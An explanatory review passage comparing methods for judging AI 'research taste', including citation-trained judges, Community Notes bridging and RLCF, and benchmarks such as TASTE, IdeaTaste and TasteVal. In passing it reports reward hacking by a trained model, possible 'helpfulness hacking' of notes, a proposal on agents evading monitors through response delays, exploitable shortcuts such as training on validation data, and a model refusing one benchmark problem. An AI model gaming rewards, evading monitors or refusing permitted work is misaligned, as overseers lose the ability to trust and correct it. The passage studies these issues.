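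The population is a panel of three language models, which vote on each pair after reading the later evidence. The population model agreed with the panel on 83 percent of its test pairs, up from 67 percent without the teacher. All the published figures for this test are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests it had only about 30 pairs.

To study individual taste, Fan and colleagues asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare 25 pairs of proposals each. The system learned from 15 of each researcher's choices and predicted the other 10. The score is order-swapped accuracy, with more weight on choices the researcher felt sure about:

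| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Population model with no personal data | 0.680 |
| With personal weights | 0.679 |
| With personal weights and rules | 0.693 |
| The same, but starting from Scientific Judge | 0.644 |
| Best rival method of personalisation | 0.642 |

Learning from the individual raised accuracy by 0.013, or about one pair in 70, which is no evidence that 15 comparisons are enough to learn a person's taste. Starting from Scientific Judge led to three or four fewer correct pairs, which could also be chance. The judge's input was only titles, abstracts and dates.

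Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. The population model gives everyone the same answer, so it couldn't be right about both researchers on any of those five. The personal models were right about both on three of them. Compared with the population model, the personal models' accuracy rose from 4 out of 10 to 8 for one researcher but fell from 7 to 6 for the other, partly because they predicted disagreement on two pairs where the researchers agreed. Fan and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it may not be typical. If two people disagree on half of all pairs, a shared model can average at most 75 percent accuracy for them.

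Fan and colleagues also let 20 researchers from several fields browse proposals in a live system. When the personal ranking and a language model prompted with the user's history selected different proposals, users engaged more with the personal ranking's selection in 68 percent of the cases that weren't ties. But this test didn't compare the personal ranking with the population model, so the gain may not come from personal taste.

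### Approval from both sides

The earlier proposal for RLCF, which Li and colleagues made for Community Notes, handles disagreement in another way. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Scoring an item by this kind of agreement is called bridging. The algorithm predicts each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", with the formula

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

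Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generously user u rates. The factors f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The note's helpfulness score is i_n, its appeal regardless of viewpoint. The algorithm infers the viewpoints from patterns of agreement among the raters, without anyone labeling them.

Suppose ten equally generous raters judge two notes. Eight have a factor of −1 and two have a factor of +1, and μ is 0.4:

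| Note | Average from the eight | Average from the two | Overall average | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.375 | 0.075 |

Both notes have the same average approval, but the first has four times the bridging score because a note can't score high with the larger camp's approval alone.

When the camps are the same size, the formula gives the same score to a note that both camps rate 0.7 and a note that one rates 1.0 and the other 0.4. To guard against this, X also holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street.

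Li and colleagues propose a reward model for RLCF that predicts how different kinds of users would rate a new note. The system would calculate i_n from these predictions and use it as the reward. This preserves the disagreement between users until the reward is calculated, whereas a citation total discards it at the start.

Li and colleagues also warn that a model might become very good at writing notes that look neutral and well sourced but aren't accurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It might also settle on a single bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, because notes that annoy nobody reliably earn a decent score. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research.

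### AI-written notes on X

X has allowed AI systems to write notes since September 2025, while people still do all the rating. In the first seven months, according to R Street, 18.0 percent of AI-written notes and 8.9 percent of human-written notes qualified for public display. But AI and human writers chose different posts, so the rates aren't a fair comparison of quality.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes that their own AI writer published between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters and 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker describe the advantage as holding across the political spectrum, which is true of these averages, although it is close to zero among right-leaning raters.

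Raters credited the AI notes with good sources more often than the human notes (58 percent against 51) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15 against 22). The AI notes' sources were somewhat better, averaging 3.5 out of 5 for factual reporting on an outside scale, against 3.2 for the human notes. But critical raters marked the AI notes as incorrect just as often as the human ones, and more often as unnecessary (37 percent against 26), sometimes because the AI had corrected a joke. The study shows that raters like AI-written notes, but it doesn't show that RLCF works, because the AI followed written instructions and hadn't trained on ratings.

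X's own system comes closer to RLCF. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) describes a version of the Grok model that X trained on what people had previously found helpful. In June 2026, the system that uses this model wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that raters found helpful enough to display. Training accounts for only part of these results, because the system also uses an ordinary Grok model as a second writer, discards drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve, and deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

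Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings, which can't reveal helpfulness hacking because a hacked note would also get good ratings. They cite earlier research that found 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that research predates AI writers. Repeating the accuracy check on the trained writer's notes would test directly for hacking.

Another experiment shows how unrepresentative a community's feedback can be. In 2026 X began to let Grok draft Community Notes and revise them in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Revision made them more helpful on average, but only 1.8 percent reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of notes by AI alone and 9.0 percent by people alone. One likely reason is that the typical note attracted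 only five raters. These raters were more polarised than others and far more active, with an average of 936 ratings each against 252. Notes also improved less after suggestions from the most ideologically extreme raters.

The news site Indicator reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Any habit those eight share therefore has much more influence, though the figure doesn't show that the notes are alike. People still add something different, since 30 percent of the posts with a helpful note in June had no AI-written proposal.

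Bridging also has a weakness that resembles citation trading. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) considers a case where a quarter of the raters coordinate against certain notes. The helpfulness of the targeted notes that still get published falls by more than half, while the helpfulness of other published notes falls by only a few percentage points.

### Would bridging suit science?

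Citation records list the citing authors, whose papers show their fields, so a developer could calculate a bridging score for research. The arguments for and against doing so are based on analogy with Community Notes, not on experiments.

Bridging looks most promising for rival schools within one specialty. Suppose one paper has 100 citations, all from a single school, and another has 60, split evenly between two schools that reject each other's methods. Fashion within one school could explain the first count but is a poor explanation for the second. A bridging score would also make it harder for a group of friends to promote each other's papers. Extending the score across fields would give credit to unusual papers whose readers mostly work outside the paper's own field.

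The formula needs negative ratings, though, and citations don't provide them. A rater on X can answer "not helpful", and the algorithm ignores people who don't answer. A missing citation needn't mean disapproval, and treating it as disapproval would penalize any paper with a small audience.

A more basic problem is that many people can't assess the work at all. Most users of X can tell whether a note about an old photograph is helpful, but a proof in number theory may have only thirty competent readers, all from one school. A score that required approval from outside that school would favour surveys, software and general-purpose methods over the proof, however good it was.

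Even among competent readers, agreement is an imperfect sign of quality. A paper that correctly shows why one school's method fails will not please that school. A generator trained on bridging scores, which reward agreement between groups that usually disagree, would learn to avoid proposing such papers.

### One judge or several

Training a single judge on pooled preferences cancels out individual quirks and provides far more data. Tong and colleagues had 720,341 citation pairs, while Fan and colleagues had only 15 comparisons per researcher. Fan and colleagues' population model did nearly as well as their personal ones. A personal judge may also be less useful to the supervisor than it sounds, because it will share her blind spots as well as her preferences.

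But if everyone relies on the same judge, research may become too uniform. Suppose there are ten approaches to a problem. The best has a 12 percent chance of working and the other nine have 10 percent each. Each succeeds or fails independently of the others, and its chance doesn't depend on how many laboratories try it. If every laboratory follows a judge that correctly picks the best approach, each makes the best choice for itself, but the field has only a 12 percent chance of success. If the laboratories spread out over all ten, the chance that at least one approach works is about 66 percent.

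A developer could use citations to train several judges with different tastes. One judge could learn from citations in theoretical papers and another from citations in applied papers, and each could reward its own generator. The supervisor could read ideas from both generators, including ideas that only one judge rated highly.

Another option is a single judge whose output shows when raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. They tested them on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one type of model, differences between replies accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent after training on the harmlessness data alone, and 53 percent after training on both. The lower figure for the combined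 data showed that the model had detected the conflict, even though its input didn't include which standard each rater had used.

A judge that gives each research idea a range of scores would separate a proposal that everybody finds mediocre from one that half the field loves and half dislikes. The two could have the same average, but a supervisor might happily give a student the second. To train such a judge on citations, developers would have to split each paper's count by citing group, because the total doesn't show how opinion differed between groups.

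## Other standards for research judgement

A judge that gave each idea a range of scores would still learn only from how the research community receives ideas. Developers can instead ask experts which of two proposals is better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* for AI safety research, which studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They measured good judgement by agreement with experienced safety researchers.

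They started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to fellows at the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked out what question might have prompted each one. It then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was whether an AI agent could evade a monitoring system more easily by noticing side effects such as delays in its responses.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers took each question. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, in percent:

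| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

Random guessing would score 50 percent. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53 to 68 percent, which reflects both discussion and the exclusion of less confident judgements. Discussion alone did not increase agreement between the two pairs. Even the rise from 59 to 68 percent among confident researchers could be due to chance, because each figure comes from fewer than 80 comparisons.

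The recorded discussions suggest why agreement was so low. In 17 percent of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23 percent, the researchers had different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs left 92 pairs in total. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models they tested, with 60 percent, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing.

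The margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points, and the way the proposals were selected may have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 graded its own drafts, and researchers saw only the stronger ones. The remaining differences between proposals may be mostly ones that language models don't detect.

Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs that came from different questions, but its overall average of 60 percent implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. The instructions told both researchers and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs. Part of the gap between models and experts therefore comes from the models' failure to follow instructions.

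The experts had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *TASTE*, doubted that either side had the resources for "a considered opinion".

### Automated safety research

Baig and colleagues want such a test because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If that work speeds up enough, human safety researchers may not keep pace, and AI systems would have to do safety research too. But a program can't check much of this research. Some of it involves forecasting the risks of systems that don't exist yet, and some involves determining whether a model is deceptive, which requires working out what the model believes and intends. An automated researcher that chose badly among such projects could waste a lot of time and computing power.

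In AI safety, a judge trained on citations would tend to favor a method that also makes chatbots more useful over a test for a danger that only future systems will pose, because everyone who builds chatbots may cite the method, while the test has a small audience. Citations also arrive slowly, so a judge trained on papers from 2024 would learn the concerns of that year and could miss newer ones.

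A popular mistake could also do more harm. If a well-cited method for detecting deception doesn't work, a company may rely on it and release a dangerous model. By then, the mistake won't have harmed the researchers who cited the method, whereas a faulty tool might have ruined their experiments.

Expert labels don't depend on audience size and involve much less delay than citations, but experts can share a mistake as easily as citing authors can. Baig and colleagues recruited their ten experts from one fellowship and one research centre, and acknowledge that the group may not represent the field.

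Baig and colleagues suggest using their test to check whether a training method improves a model's judgement of safety research. RLCF is an obvious candidate, but the 19 models in their results are all general ones. The nearest evidence is from Fan and colleagues' study, where the system predicted the choices of seven quantum researchers slightly less well when it started from Scientific Judge. Baig and colleagues share their data with safety researchers on request, so somebody could run Scientific Judge on it before and after citation training. The test has only 92 pairs, though. If training changed the verdict on 30 of them, at least 21 of those changes would have to be improvements for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

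### Good designs, disputed questions

*TASTE* gives each proposal one overall score. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, scored the design of a study separately from the choice of question. Their test, SnyderBench, is named after James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who once supervised Hall. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, and gave the models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste.

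Doctoral students and AI models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing who had written which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach them more about something important.

GPT-4's designs won only 9 percent of comparisons. It tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states differ in many other ways. Nearly all the models released since January 2026 beat Snyder on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which events split people or places into comparable groups almost by accident. According to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93 percent of the design comparisons. But no OpenAI model exceeded 50 percent on the choice of question, and only Anthropic's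 Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder.

The design result makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and the models could draw on methods developed since. A proposal can also assume that the right data exist, whereas Snyder had to find them.

The result for questions is harder to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Random grading would move every model's score towards 50 percent and leave about half of the models above it. No OpenAI model scored above 50 percent, which suggests that the graders, perhaps mainly the AI ones, shared some preference. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a research question partly because a human thought of it, but that can't easily explain these results, since the graders didn't know which questions came from a human.

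A model that designs studies better than a leading professor would be very useful to the supervisor's student once the project was chosen, but it might not help the supervisor choose it.

### What the field did next

Experts' opinions are expensive, and in both tests the experts often disagreed. Researchers also show their opinions by what they choose to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) define research taste as judging what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try, and they use a field's next papers as the standard. They gave AI agents access to the literature up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals. They compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with papers that people published between January and August 2026 in four areas of computer science.

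They compared proposals with papers at two levels. For citations, they divided the number of sources that a proposal and a paper share by the total number of different sources the two cite. If a proposal cites 30 works, a paper cites 40 and they have ten in common, the overlap is 10/60, or 17 percent. To compute the score, they matched each proposal with the closest paper and each paper with the closest proposal.

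For ideas, a language model broke each document into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model decided which parts matched. Rare matches count for more, according to the formula

weight = −log₂ p

where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. If half of them match on the type of contribution, it gets a weight of 1. If only one in sixteen matches on the research plan, the plan gets a weight of 4.

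Human papers don't match each other closely either. In machine learning systems, the largest of the four areas, papers from 2026 scored 20.8 percent against one another on citations and 13.6 percent on ideas. Zhong and colleagues treat these figures as the human level. Across all areas, the agents averaged about 26 percent of the human level on citations and 18 percent on ideas. They often found the problems that people went on to study but rarely the specific approaches. The gap remained even when the agents produced up to 17 times as many proposals.

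Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a paper from August 2026 can respond to a discovery from February, while the agents' library had no papers from after December. The models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results are weak evidence about the best models available.

Scoring proposals by how well they match later work rewards conformity. Suppose 90 of a field's next 100 papers use the same fashionable method and the other ten each try something different. A proposal that uses the fashionable method could match all 90, while a proposal that anticipates one of the other ten would match only that paper. The score then measures popularity, as citation counts do, but by what researchers work on instead of what they cite. Planck's quantum theory would have scored badly against the physics papers of 1901.

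The score may favour something other than good ideas. When agents could read one another's earlier proposals, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, covered 5.95 percent of the human ideas in machine learning systems, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released 15 months later, covered 2.32 percent. Zhong and colleagues point out that newer models therefore gained little from any 2026 papers in their training data. But it would be surprising if the older model had more than twice the taste. Its ideas may have been vaguer or more conventional, either of which makes a match easier.

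The best defence of the method is a blinded review in which experts compared AI proposals with papers from 2026. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those that matched no human paper did worst, so most of them were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities the field had missed. This is good evidence about the average unmatched proposal, but weaker evidence about the rare one that is better than anything the field is doing, which experts in that field may not recognise.

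### Trying the ideas out

Experiments can show when experts and whole fields are wrong. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. Two of them also worked on the idea generator that proposes methods for a stated goal.

Their labels come from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. They took the ideas from the papers behind each result and formed 11,488 pairs. Both ideas in a pair address the same goal, so a model can't score well by picking the more popular problem. They removed the names of models and authors from the descriptions. They also removed the findings, so a model can't rely on claims of success.

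| Model | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, without special training | 61.1 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, trained to give only the answer | 77.1 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, trained to reason first | 71.35 |

The second model learned by imitating the correct answers, with no reinforcement learning. Teaching a model to explain its predictions was harder. When Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, the model hacked the reward and left its reasoning incomplete. As with Scientific Judge, the reward depended on the answer, not the argument for it. They solved this by training the model on sample explanations, some written by GPT-5 and others taken from papers, before using reinforcement learning. The model that explained its predictions was still less accurate than the one that only gave answers.

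Benchmark scores are closer than citations to what the supervisor wants to know, since they show whether a method worked. But she can't use them to compare her two proposals, which have different goals, and they don't measure whether a goal was worth pursuing. A method can get the top score on a benchmark that nobody needs, and much good research produces no benchmark score.

Experiments also reveal a weakness in expert ratings. Chenglei Si and colleagues had researchers in language processing rate ideas by people and by models without knowing which were which, and the models' ideas were rated higher. A follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), examined how ideas fared when researchers carried them out. By Zhong and colleagues' account, the models' lead narrowed. The ratings had partly rewarded ideas that sounded good on paper. This counts against expert preferences as a final standard,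 and at least as much against the preferences of Scientific Thinker's voters, who never saw an idea put into practice.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models learn from experiments as they go. Each model got an AI research problem and 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. The model decided what to try and interpreted the results, but a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each of the eight problems served as the standard.

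They define this kind of taste as efficiency:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. It refused one of the eight problems, and with only seven left, the true multiplier could be from 1.15 to 4.37. Even the low end is above the experts' level of 1. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

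In the same experiments, the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has grown more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a problem usually slows down. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to a score, and the expert reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 in 20 hours and finishes at 1.1. Its multiplier is 2, but its final result is only 10 percent better.

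Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. They also supplied the problems, so the test leaves out the decision about what to study. A model could do very well on it and still be a poor guide to which project deserves a year of work. A high score also wouldn't show that the model could take over the whole job of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that AI can't yet do so for AI R&D, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

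### A clear test and a composite score

All these standards measure whether an idea is popular, promising or successful. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) instead tests whether an idea could be shown to be wrong. Its test, Lit2Test, gives a model four related papers that leave a question open. The model must state the gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could test it, the deciding measurement, and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis.

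Four models wrote proposals for 200 such groups of papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the proposals in pairs. GPT-5.2 ranked first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Wang, Yuan and colleagues excluded 250 of the 1,200 comparisons from the ranking because the verdict changed with the order of presentation or included a tie. A second judge from a different company produced the same ranking.

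Once the form required a result that would refute the idea, nearly every proposal included a reasonable one. The refuting result alone decided the winner in only one of the 180 judgements examined closely. The better models designed smaller experiments and chose more informative measurements. These differences are useful for training because a missing comparison is easier to point out than a lack of taste.

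The weakness is that a trivial question can have an excellent test. A proposal to test whether chatbots give longer answers on Tuesdays would have a clear hypothesis, a cheap experiment and an obvious result that would refute it. The human check was also limited, since three computer science undergraduates judged 90 of the pairs and their agreement with one another was low. When the AI judge gave a firm verdict, though, the majority of them usually agreed with it.

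Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) widen the range of subjects in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*. They ask models to score 300 papers from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance, and compare the scores with an index that combines seven measures. They call the index a gold standard, but no expert rated the papers. Citations make up 29.5 percent of the index and journal prestige 15.3 percent. They weighted the other five measures by how well each predicted citations or journal prestige among 998 papers in quantum physics, so the whole index depends on how papers were received.

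Strangely, a mathematician who works alone loses points, because the size and international spread of the team count for 10.1 percent. Models usually did better when they could use research tools, one of which looks up the paper's citation count. With or without the tools, their scores for disruptiveness and the two kinds of novelty had almost no correlation with the index. The benchmark is useful mainly as a warning that a test of "taste" may be one more test of how papers are received.

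### Why the results don't line up

The standards differ in what they treat as the truth and in how a model could do well without good judgement:

| Work | Source of truth | Delay | Main cost | What a model could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Citation counts | Years | Collecting records | Fashion, famous names, invented results |
| Baig and colleagues | Other experts' scores | Days or weeks | Experts' time | Assumptions that a small group shares |
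| Hall and Myers | Graders' choices | Days or weeks | Graders' time | Designs that assume perfect data |
| Zhong and colleagues | The field's next papers | Months | Running many agents | Vague or conventional ideas |
| Mule and colleagues | Benchmark scores | Until somebody runs the experiment | Low if results are public | Benchmarks that measure little of value |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Results of new experiments | Up to five days per attempt | Processors and experts | Forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the validation data |
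| Wang, Yuan and colleagues | An AI judge's verdict | Minutes | Low | Trivial questions with tidy tests |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | An index of publication statistics | Years | Collecting records | Looking up the citation count |

Much of the appeal of citations is that they save time. In *TASTE*, researchers spent about 90 hours scoring and discussing proposals to produce 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. At that rate, 720,341 pairs would take one person about 350 years of full-time work.

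A model can pass one of these tests and fail another because they require different abilities. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 designs excellent political studies but doesn't choose better questions than Snyder did. In *TasteVal*, a model sees the result of each experiment before planning the next, so it can recover from a bad first guess. In *TASTE*, it reads two proposals and has to choose one. The supervisor's decision is like the choice in *TASTE*, although her student's year will be more like *TasteVal*.

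The standards can also contradict each other. Suppose the data project is easy, popular and certain to work, while the training method is risky and unpopular. The data project would do better when judged by citations or by what the field publishes next. Colleagues who care most about importance might prefer the training method, and an experiment might prove them wrong. A model that agreed perfectly with any one of these standards would have to disagree with some of the others.

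For similar reasons, the percentages are not comparable. Scientific Judge's 83 percent on citations, the forecasting model's 77 percent on benchmarks and Fable 5's 60 percent on safety proposals come from pairs of very different difficulty. The meaning of 50 percent also varies. In *TASTE* it is the score expected from random guessing, while in SnyderBench it means doing as well as a leading scholar. In *IdeaTaste*, 100 percent of the human level means only that proposals resemble human papers as much as those papers resemble each other.

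A better comparison would run the same models, including Scientific Judge and its starting model, on several of the tests and check whether they rank in the same order. The benchmark forecasts would be a good first test because they have 869 pairs, enough to detect a much smaller change than the 92 in *TASTE*. If citation training improved the forecasts, it would have taught the judge something about which ideas work.
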